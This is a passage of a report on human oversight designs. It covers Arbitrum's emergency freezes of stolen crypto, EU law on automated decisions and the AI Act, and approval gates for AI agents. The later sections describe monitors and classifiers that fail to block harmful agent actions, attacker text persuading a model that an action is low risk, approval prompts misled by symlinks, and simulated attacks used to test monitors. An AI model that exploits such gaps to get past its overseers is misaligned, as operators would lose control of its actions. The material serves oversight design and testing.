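The council's report on the April freeze, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dates it to 11:26 pm on 21 April. But The Block reported the freeze at 12:26 am that day in *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026), so it must have happened on the evening of the 20th. The frozen ether was about a quarter of the $292 million stolen from KelpDAO, a service whose users deposit ether in exchange for a token. A six-week vote would have given the thief plenty of time to move the ether.

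In May the council fixed a flaw that nobody had exploited. According to the report on that action, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), an outsider could have prevented the ArbitrumDAO from carrying out votes on core changes. Any attempt would have waited seven days in a queue, where the council could have cancelled it. In this case the delay helped the people making the repair, because it would have held up an attack while leaving the council free to act.

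### Returning frozen money

After the April freeze, the council let ARB holders decide what to do with the ether. Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, proposed sending it to a joint relief effort for people who had lost money. They disclosed that they were among those affected and estimated that the process would take 49 days.

Several delegates, who vote on behalf of other holders, wanted to move faster because users of Aave, a lending service, might not be able to wait. In a reply to *[Constitutional] AIP*, one delegate said the Security Council could act again, but thought this would breach the constitution because a slow refund is not a security emergency. The delegate preferred to find someone who would lend the relief effort the same amount until the vote took effect. Others argued over who should benefit, with some wanting Arbitrum's users repaid in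 full first and some wanting equal treatment because the money had never belonged to Arbitrum.

A US court became involved on 1 May. The news site Unchained reports that families with more than $877 million in unpaid judgments against North Korea claimed the ether, arguing that it was North Korean property. Their lawyer, Charlie Gerstein, posted a restraining notice addressed to the ArbitrumDAO on its forum. In a preliminary vote, 90.96 per cent supported releasing the ether, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026).

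On 8 May the judge allowed ARB holders to vote on moving the ether to Aave LLC, a US company, which would have to hold it until the court decided what should happen next. Aave Labs and colleagues amended their proposal to match, so ARB holders were now voting on who should hold the ether, and the court would decide whether it could go to the victims.

The final vote also gave people time to check the transaction. In the discussion of *[Constitutional] AIP*, a delegate noticed that the code would transfer 0.05 ETH less than the amended proposal specified. Another participant worked out that the difference probably covered the transaction fee, about $100 on a transfer worth some $65 million. The mismatch was harmless, but its discovery shows that at least one voter had compared the code with the text.

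The October freeze has followed a similar course. Thieves had taken $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World’s biggest crypto heist* (2026). A week later, Binance asked the ArbitrumDAO to return the part frozen on Arbitrum. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that Binance offered to compensate Arbitrum's foundation, its developers and the council's members without limit for any legal claims.

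CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour by 2 December, just above the minimum turnout of 150 million. Voting was due to close on 4 December, and any transfer would come at least 18 days later. Binance would wait almost eight weeks for assets that the council had frozen on the day of the theft. A court injunction could delay the transfer further.

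The freeze also kept a large block of voting power from the thief, because ARB tokens carry votes and the 74.6 million frozen tokens equal about half the minimum turnout.

### Freezes on other networks

Other networks have used different people to do the same job. In May 2025, after a theft of about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, the operators of Sui's computers froze about $160 million by refusing to process transactions from the thief's addresses. The operators and other holders of Sui's token then voted overwhelmingly to return the money. In November 2025, the operators of another network, Berachain, responded to a theft by halting the whole network, which also stopped unrelated payments.

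Circle and Tether, which issue stablecoins (tokens meant to be worth one dollar each), can each decide alone to freeze their coins at a particular address. Both froze assets after the Binance theft, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Binance’s possible hack triggers US$3 billion freeze in crypto assets* (2026). This is faster than collecting nine signatures, but coin holders do not elect the people who decide.

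### Arguments over emergency power

The case for a council rests mainly on the April and October freezes, when waiting for a vote would probably have meant losing the money. A mistaken freeze is also easier to undo than a theft once the thief has moved the money out of reach. ARB holders can return the frozen assets, though the owner cannot use them for weeks.

Critics point to how the council carried out the April freeze. It briefly changed a core contract so that it could transfer the ether without the holder's signature, then changed it back. Robby Greenfield, a commenter who supported the freeze, noted in the forum that the council could do this to any address. Users who originally needed to trust only the code now also have to trust that nine of the council's twelve members will not misuse this power or lose control of their signing keys.

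Another supporter of the freeze wrote that everyone already knew about the council. The constitution already let the council make any software change in an emergency, but the freeze stretched the usual idea of an emergency. The constitution's example is a critical vulnerability that could seriously compromise the network, whereas the KelpDAO theft began outside Arbitrum, which was working normally. The council's report explains the technical steps in detail but gives little reasoning for why the theft qualified as an emergency.

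Several commenters therefore asked for standing written criteria on when the council may freeze assets in an emergency, who may request a freeze and how soon a vote must follow. At present, nine members who can move assets to a frozen address could technically send them anywhere, so a quick freeze stays separate from the slower decision about who gets the money largely because the council shows restraint.

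A council can also have much less power. ENS, a service that gives blockchain addresses readable names, created one because turnout among token holders was low relative to the size of its treasury, which made a hostile takeover easier. ENS's *security council* describes a body that can cancel a harmful proposal after a vote but cannot propose or start anything itself. After two years, anyone can remove its power. ENS acknowledges that until then, an attacker who controlled the whole council could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish it. This would block ENS's decisions, but the attacker could not use the council to take ENS's money. This kind of council could not have helped Compound once Proposal 62 was live, because no pending change was left to cancel.

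## European law's requirement of human oversight

The developers of a blockchain contract can decide whether anyone should have the power to intervene, but two European Union (EU) laws limit what banks, employers and public authorities may leave to software. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions about people that software makes on its own. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, but that requirement does not apply yet.

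### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

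Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that the word "solely", read literally, means the rule stops applying as soon as any person takes part. That reading gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

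The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a debt and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan applicant known as OQ, SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined its method but withheld the details. It argued that lenders made the decisions and it only supplied information. OQ complained unsuccessfully to the local data protection authority, then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

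The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It also considered the score's effect serious, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in legal protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give that information, and the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

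### What a nominal signature is worth

After this judgment, Article 22 may still apply to a decision that a person has signed. If a loan officer signs every refusal but almost never departs from the score, the score itself may count as the decision.

The CJEU did not specify how much reliance on a score is too much. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the outcome depended on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about how lenders used the score. If officers refused 98 per cent of low-scoring applicants, the case would look much like SCHUFA's, but the CJEU did not say what would follow at 70 per cent. The court also ruled on a score that one company calculated and another used. The same reasoning probably applies when a bank does both, but the court did not decide that.

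Records of how often staff depart from a score can help show whether they have a real part in the decision, but how often they agree with the score is a poor guide to how well they check it. Green warns that rules that treat frequent agreement as a sign of automation encourage people to override software, although research suggests that these overrides often make decisions worse. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges frequently overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release defendants before trial, which increased detention.

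Even if Article 22 applies, the decision can be lawful under one of the exceptions. A human then intervenes only after the decision, and only if the person affected asks. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask, and that the harm may already have happened. In Michigan, people accused of benefit fraud did not challenge most of the findings, which supports his objection.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

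In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU technology law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

National governments have moved closer to the existing rule. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise draft, keeps the prohibition. It also clarifies the exception for contracts, so that a lender could call an automated decision "necessary" even if a person could have made it. The exception would be easier to use, and more applicants would depend on asking for human intervention after the decision.

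The governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its position. Until the institutions agree on a new text, the current Article 22 remains in force.

### What Article 14 requires of providers

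The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public services and medicine.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

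- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

These abilities depend on one another. A bank employee can overrule a credit score only if the software lets them record a different decision, and they have little reason to overrule it unless they know what the score leaves out. A stop button is most useful when a system is doing something visibly dangerous. If the harm consists of many refusals that each look reasonable, someone has to notice the pattern before they know to stop the system.

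Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Parasuraman and Manzey had already found that training and instructions do not prevent this bias. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to recognise faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

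A second person prevents more errors when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 60 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 36 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, perhaps because both are looking at the same blurred photograph, both will still confirm 60 per cent. "Separately" should therefore mean at least that the second officer does not see the first one's answer.

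Over-reliance is a concern here. Green cites research in which police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. But EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. This exception could cover many of the authorities most likely to use the technology.

### The deployer's duty to assign competent people

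Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

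According to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, oversight relies on a person who knows enough to see when something may be wrong. That person also needs the authority to question the system, so a bank could not meet this duty by giving a junior clerk a list of scores to confirm. The duty to support overseers can reasonably be read to include giving them enough time, although the act sets no maximum caseload.

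The EU has relaxed a separate duty on general AI training. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulation left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, so the people who oversee high-risk systems will still have to be competent.

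### When the rules will apply

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The same regulation, part of the digital omnibus that has already become law, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
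| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Most other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The rule in the last row creates a large exemption. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling copies without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stays the same. Employers who use those copies are also exempt from Article 26.

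The rules for products may also change before they take effect. By August 2027 the Commission must identify cases in which existing product law gives equal protection, and it can limit some of the AI Act's requirements in those cases, including Article 14. The EU has also moved machinery to separate rules, which the Commission must update to provide a consistent level of protection.

The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, each company has to work out for itself what it means to oversee a system "effectively". National authorities were also late setting up the bodies that will check compliance.

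The European Commission's guidance is also incomplete. In July 2026 its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were in draft, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission must also write guidelines on how to apply the requirements, including Articles 14 and 26, but the amended provision sets no deadline for them. It sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap with product law.

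### The experiment in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, tested human oversight in hiring and lending, both high-risk uses under the AI Act. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers compared a system programmed to be fair with a generic one that gave discriminatory advice. They then interviewed some of the participants and held workshops with them and with policymakers and specialists in fair AI.

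Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender when they used the fair system, although their own biases still influenced those choices. In this experiment, changing the system's advice therefore reduced discrimination more than having a professional review it.

The interviews suggest one reason. Participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An overseer with the authority to reject a recommendation may not see discrimination as grounds for doing so.

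Discrimination is also hard to see in a single case. Suppose a system recommends 60 of 100 qualified men for interview and 45 of 100 equally qualified women. A recruiter who sees one rejected woman cannot tell whether she is among the 15 who would have been recommended at the men's rate. The gap becomes obvious when someone counts the results for both groups, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model. Auditing many decisions is therefore a better way to find this kind of error than having a person approve each one.

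The result may not apply to mistakes that are visible in the file, such as an income with an extra zero, which a loan officer may easily spot. The experiment also took place outside participants' normal work, where their employers might have given them better instructions or punished a discriminatory decision.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and related documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that most research contradicts the documents' shared assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes.

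Green's second objection is that the rules make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency can reassure critics that a person makes the final decision, even if that person rarely corrects anything. If the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who used it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators. Green thinks the chief and the vendors bore more of the responsibility, because they had chosen to use a system that the chief said was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

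Green finds a similar problem in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score that cannot change a sentence serves no purpose, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

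Under his alternative, an agency would have to justify both the algorithm and its oversight before using them. He does not propose removing people from these decisions.

The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable, since even perfect oversight would not make an unjust use fair. If it is acceptable, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision requires. A trustworthy algorithm could make simple, rule-based decisions largely by itself, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that require a lot of discretion. In cases between these, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them.

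The agency would then have to show that its overseers could do their job. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the professionals who would use the system. If the tests went well, the agency could adopt the system but would have to keep monitoring how staff used it.

Finally, the agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green bases this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the city council learned of the welfare model only after years of development.

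This process would have drawbacks. A strict standard for algorithms could leave a biased human process in place, as happened in Amsterdam. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm need not keep its old process, but a better one still needs funding.

### Whether capable overseers solve the problem

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it requires much more than a person's presence. Overseers must understand the system, know about automation bias and have the power to stop the system or reject its output. Green wrote before the SCHUFA judgment and studied an early proposal for the act, so he was partly criticising weaker rules. A bank that relied on an untrained clerk's signature would break the AI Act once its rules applied, and might already be breaking the GDPR.

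The evidence for this reply is mixed. Authority is clearly not enough, because the testers in Anthropic's coding experiment could refuse any command but stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. Experience only partly helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, and it did not enable the professionals in Italy and Germany to prevent discrimination.

Better understanding is the most promising part of the reply, but whether it helps depends on what overseers learn. Green cites studies in which explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and others in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at finding its errors. Information about an action's effects seems more useful, as the experiment with approval screens suggested.

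Green also acknowledges some successes. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors by an algorithm that scored reports of neglect and abuse. He thinks some techniques could improve oversight, such as making people record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. None of this evidence tests all of Article 14's requirements together, so the defenders may be right about a well-equipped overseer. But authority, training and explanations have each failed in some experiments, so the defenders cannot assume that combining them will work.

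The requirement's effect will depend largely on how authorities check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a lending system has an override button and that staff have attended a course. In an experiment, the inspector could plant applications with known errors, as researchers have done with mammograms, and a bank that passed the checklist could still miss them.

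Article 14's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system could support the stricter test and so bring European law closer to Green's proposal. The AI Act already contains a limited version of the written justification he proposes. Before first using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that use credit scores, must assess the risks to people's rights and describe how human oversight will work. They must send the results to a regulator, but they do not need its approval or a public vote, and they do not have to prove that their overseers catch errors.

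## Approval and escalation designs compared

The eight cases put people at different points between a request and its consequences.

| Case | Place of the person | What triggers review | What the reviewer sees | Power to stop | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Approval gate before an action | Any action that standing rules do not settle | Text of the command | Can refuse the action | Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands; a classifier blocked 89% |
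| Consumer assistants | Approval gate before an action | A message, file transfer or purchase | A description, sometimes with history and effects | Can refuse the action | People refused 45% to 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the screen |
| Code review | Approval gate before a merge | A finished change | The code and test results | Can block the merge, but not undo earlier actions | Programmers fixed 39% of silent defects |
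| Cancer screening | One or two readers for every image | A top risk score adds the second reader | The image and the score | Decides whether to recall the woman | Screening caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without AI |
| Benefit fraud (Michigan) | Investigators in some cases, then appeals | A mismatch in wages, or an appeal | The case file | Could clear a person, but not change the rule | The state reversed 85% of automated findings and 44% of investigators' findings |
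| Ethical review (Amsterdam) | Advisers and officials around a pilot | A stage of the project | Bias tests and plans | The alderman could end the project; advisers could not | The city stopped after the pilot; no catch rate |
| Blockchain contracts | Token holders and an emergency council | A proposal or an emergency | Public code and transactions | Nine of 12 council members can change the software | Arbitrum's council froze about a quarter of the ether stolen from KelpDAO |
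| European law | An overseer whom the deployer assigns | Use of a high-risk system | The output and help in interpreting it | Must be able to override or stop the system | In one experiment, professionals did not prevent discrimination |

The studies counted different things under different conditions, so the last column is not a ranking of the designs. For example, each tester in the coding experiment encountered one dangerous command, whereas half the requests on the assistants' approval screens were unsafe.

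Most of these reviewers could stop the case in front of them, and they failed more often because they did not see what was wrong than because they lacked the power to act. The text of a command did not show its effects, and averaged wages made honest claimants in Michigan look guilty. Amsterdam's Participation Council, by contrast, objected clearly but had no power to act on its objection.

The designs differ most in what the person decides. Someone answering a permission prompt decides on one action, while an alderman or a vote of token holders decides on a whole system. Reviewers of individual cases cannot fix a faulty rule, and the bodies that set rules are usually too slow to handle those cases themselves.

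The designs also differ in what happens when no one responds. A permission prompt keeps the action blocked, silence counted as fraud in Michigan, and a blockchain timelock lets an approved change take effect.

### An approval gate, step by step

Suppose an AI agent handles a company's invoices and wants to pay a supplier €4,000. A sound approval gate would work as follows:

1. Software outside the agent records the exact action, including the amount and the account number.
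2. Fixed rules class the payment by its risk and by how easily the company could reverse it.
3. If the payment needs approval, the system suspends it before any money moves.
4. The system sends the request, with the invoice and other evidence, to someone who has authority to spend €4,000.
5. That person approves or refuses the payment. If nobody answers by a deadline, a default applies.
6. The system checks that the payment still matches what the person approved.
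7. The system makes the payment once.
8. The system logs what happened, who decided and when.

The record in step 1 should not come from the agent, because its description may be wrong. In Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the system saves the function the agent is calling and its arguments, then pauses before the function runs. Even an accurate command can mislead the reviewer. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) cites security companies' reports of approval prompts that named one file while a symbolic link redirected the change to another.

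For step 2, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends fixed rules rather than a language model. An attacker's text could persuade a model that a dangerous action is low-risk. A model may assess the risk, but the fixed rules check its assessment. The rules can also account for circumstances such as an unusual hour or a sudden rise in the number of payments.

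AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run without human involvement, medium-risk actions run while the system notifies an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. Under the company's stricter security guidance, one reviewer must approve even low-risk changes. This could add thousands of approval requests a day.

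A gate of this kind can fit into an existing zero trust system. Microsoft describes a policy decision point that can return "require approval" as well as "allow" or "deny".

A suspended agent must be able to resume after a long wait for approval. Cloudflare's system stores the pending request so that it survives if the program shuts down. After approval, the system reruns the agent's code but reads the results of completed steps from a log instead of repeating them.

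In step 4, AWS wants the reviewer to see the action, its likely consequences and the agent's reasoning. The reasoning could persuade the reviewer to accept a bad payment, which is why Anthropic withholds it from its classifier. A safer screen would put independently recorded facts first and label the agent's explanation as the agent's own.

### Tying the approval to the action

An approval is of little use if the agent can later change a detail such as the account number. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend tying each approval to the exact action and checking again if any detail changes.

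European payment law already requires something similar for many online payments. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the customer proves their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, and this produces a single-use code for the payment. The bank must show the customer the amount and the recipient, and changing either one invalidates the code.

This works well for a payment because two details capture most of what matters. Software deployments are harder. A developer may approve a script that installs a new version of a program, but the script reads other files when it runs. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* examined 542 commits (saved sets of changes to a project). In 296 of them (55 per cent), the approved file stayed the same while files it depended on changed, so a check of the approved file alone would have missed those changes.

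The paper proposes tying the approval to the contents of every file the deployment will read. This requires a reliable way to list those files. Agents may not be reliable enough to do it, since they named five different sets of files for the same task.

### When nobody answers

Without a deadline, an agent can wait indefinitely for a reviewer who is on holiday. Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims sends a reminder after 4 hours, escalates to a manager after 24 hours and stops waiting after 7 days. Those times would not suit an invoice due tomorrow, so each kind of action needs its own deadline.

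If the second reviewer also does not answer, AWS recommends a safe fallback, which usually means blocking the action. Tallam applies the same principle to technical failures, allowing an action only if every relevant control has confirmed it. If silence counted as approval, an attacker could get a payment through by flooding the reviewer with requests.

Requiring approval before the system acts is a poor default when delay causes the harm. If software detects that a thief is emptying an account, waiting a day for permission to freeze it would give the thief time to finish. The system should take the step that is easier to reverse and ask a person soon afterwards, much as Arbitrum's council froze assets and left token holders to decide who should get them.

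Yan suggests a gentler version for reversible actions by consumer assistants. The assistant would show a short countdown, then act unless the user cancelled. Users wouldn't have to respond to approve an action, but the countdown would protect only those looking at the screen.

Frequent timeouts suggest that the approval gate is overloaded. AWS advises companies to monitor the length of the queue. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, recommends comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. If there isn't enough time, it suggests removing the action from the approval queue and letting the machine act alone within set limits.

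### Lasting permissions

People can also bypass a gate by approving too much at once. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, the share with a standing rule allowing some shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Zhong and colleagues explain that some users accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

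A permission to "make payments" would remove the approval in steps 3 to 6 for every future payment, including one to a thief. AWS says companies should not issue such unlimited permissions. It accepts lasting permissions for routine work if each covers a specific command, resource or pattern of details. People should be able to inspect and withdraw these permissions, and high-risk actions should either be ineligible for them or require fresh confirmation at intervals.

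The same European payment rules show how to set limits. A bank may skip the usual identity check for an online payment of up to €30, but only while payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. It may also skip the check for later payments in a series if the recipient and amount stay the same. For recipients the customer listed as trusted, it may skip the check for any amount, but it must still monitor payments for fraud.

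An invoicing agent could have similar limits. It might pay one named supplier up to €500 a month without human approval, but need approval again if the supplier's account number changed.

### A day with 10,000 actions

This example is only illustrative, because its rates come from different studies. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful.

If 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful, a person who reviews every action and catches 13.6 per cent of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop about 1. A classifier with an 89 per cent catch rate and a 0.4 per cent false alarm rate would flag about 49 actions, 9 of them harmful and 40 harmless.

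The company can let those blocks stand or ask a person about each one. In Yan's experiment, people refused 54 per cent of the excess actions that an automated reviewer sent them. At that rate, the person would stop about 5 of the 9 harmful actions and approve the other 4. This estimate also assumes that the person mistakenly refuses 8.3 per cent of harmless actions, the rate for the conventional approval screen.

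| Design | Actions a person reviews | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reviews everything | 10,000 | About 1 | Unknown |
| Classifier's blocks stand | 0 | About 9 | About 40 |
| Person decides on blocked actions | 49 | About 5 | About 3 |

A person who reviews only blocked actions can either confirm a block or release the action, so they cannot increase the number of harmful actions the system stops. Their review is useful for releasing the 40 harmless actions the system blocked.

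With these rates, letting the blocks stand stops about 4 more harmful actions a day and about 37 more harmless ones. Blocking is therefore better if one harmful action does more harm than about nine mistaken blocks. Deleting a customer database would easily do that much harm, but buying an unwanted $12 insurance policy might not.

A mistaken block can also do little harm. Coding agents often find another way to finish a task, so a company can block an action first and ask a person only when the agent gets stuck. This may not suit a consumer assistant, which may have no substitute for the airport ride it was trying to book.

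### How sensitive the example is to its rates

The difference between the two human reviewers is much less certain than the table suggests. In the table, the person who sees every action stops 1 harmful action and the person who sees only blocked actions stops 5. But Yan's participants refused 60 per cent of excess actions when they reviewed everything. If we use Yan's rates for both designs, the person who sees every action stops 6 harmful actions and the person who sees only blocked actions still stops 5.

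Detection rates vary between tests. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an online game in which players caught about two-thirds of threats over 40,000 plays. The players were probably more suspicious than people approving commands during a normal workday.

There is still good reason to expect escalation to help, because harmful actions make up 18 per cent of the blocked actions in the example but only 0.1 per cent of all actions. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a research review, reports that baggage screeners and radiologists miss more targets when targets are rare. In Yan's experiment, 7 of 18 actions were excessive, so the 60 per cent rate would probably not hold for someone reviewing 10,000 actions with only 10 harmful ones.

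The classifier's rates could also be too favourable. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test by Ji and colleagues, in which an earlier version of auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have blocked and stopped 19.8 per cent of the others. At those rates, the classifier would catch only 2 of the 10 harmful actions and raise nearly 2,000 false alarms. The test used deliberately ambiguous requests, so these figures are closer to a bad case than to typical use. A company should measure its own classifier before deciding what happens when it blocks an action.

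### The reviewer's time

The median decision with Hossain and colleagues' organised screen took 33 seconds. At that pace, a person would need 92 hours to review all 10,000 actions, but only about 27 minutes to review the 49 that were blocked.

Yan's participants were faster, averaging 8 seconds per action when they saw all 18 actions and 12 seconds when they saw 10. Those who saw 10 did not refuse a larger share of excess actions, despite spending longer on each. Even at 8 seconds each, reviewing 10,000 actions would still take about 22 hours.

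Escalation therefore gives the reviewer time to work carefully. At 10 minutes per blocked action, the day's cases would take about eight hours. Programmers spent roughly 10 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a silent defect, although the experiment does not show how many bad commands a reviewer would catch in the same time.

Accuracy alone does not show how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, the first needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the second 29.6 per cent. The second system may have needed less review because it gave better signals about which answers to check.

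The largest AI companies send far less to people. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), dedicated safety reviewers see less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity. In the example, that would be less than one action a day. AI monitors examine most of the rest, but they have gaps in coverage and sometimes fail.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting cases with known answers, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

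Airports routinely test screeners with a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it. When a screener spots the picture, the system immediately displays a message that it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training. But some of the pictures look artificial, so the scores may not show how well a screener would find a real weapon.

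*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) explains how an organisation could run such a test. It should first define the kind of error it wants reviewers to find and when they must find it. It then mixes new examples of that error with clean cases and counts false alarms as well as misses. The paper combines the two in a score called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

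where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors with 5 per cent false alarms scores about 2.5. Another who catches 90 per cent but refuses half of the clean cases scores only 1.3.

In the paper's illustration, the score has a standard error of about 0.25 with 100 errors and 100 clean cases, so a score of 2.5 could plausibly mean anything from 2 to 3. If the company in the example added two or three planted errors to its 49 daily cases, it would need about 40 days to collect 100 of them. The share of harmful cases would barely change, because it is already 18 per cent. Adding as many planted errors to a queue where harmful actions are very rare could make reviewers unusually alert.

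Planted cases also need answers that experts agree on. In scalex.dev's game, 46 per cent of players approved a command that displayed a developer's shell settings. The command is dangerous only if the developer keeps passwords in them, so a player who doesn't know whether they do can only guess.

AI companies already test their automated reviewers in this way. The safety company Apollo Research inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to improve auto mode. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw, fell from 12 to 7 per cent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* found no comparable published test of the human reviewers who handle the cases these systems escalate.

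### Override rates and second readings

Override rates, which measure how often reviewers overrule a machine, are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares them with the machine's known error rate, because someone who never overrules a machine that makes mistakes is not reviewing it.

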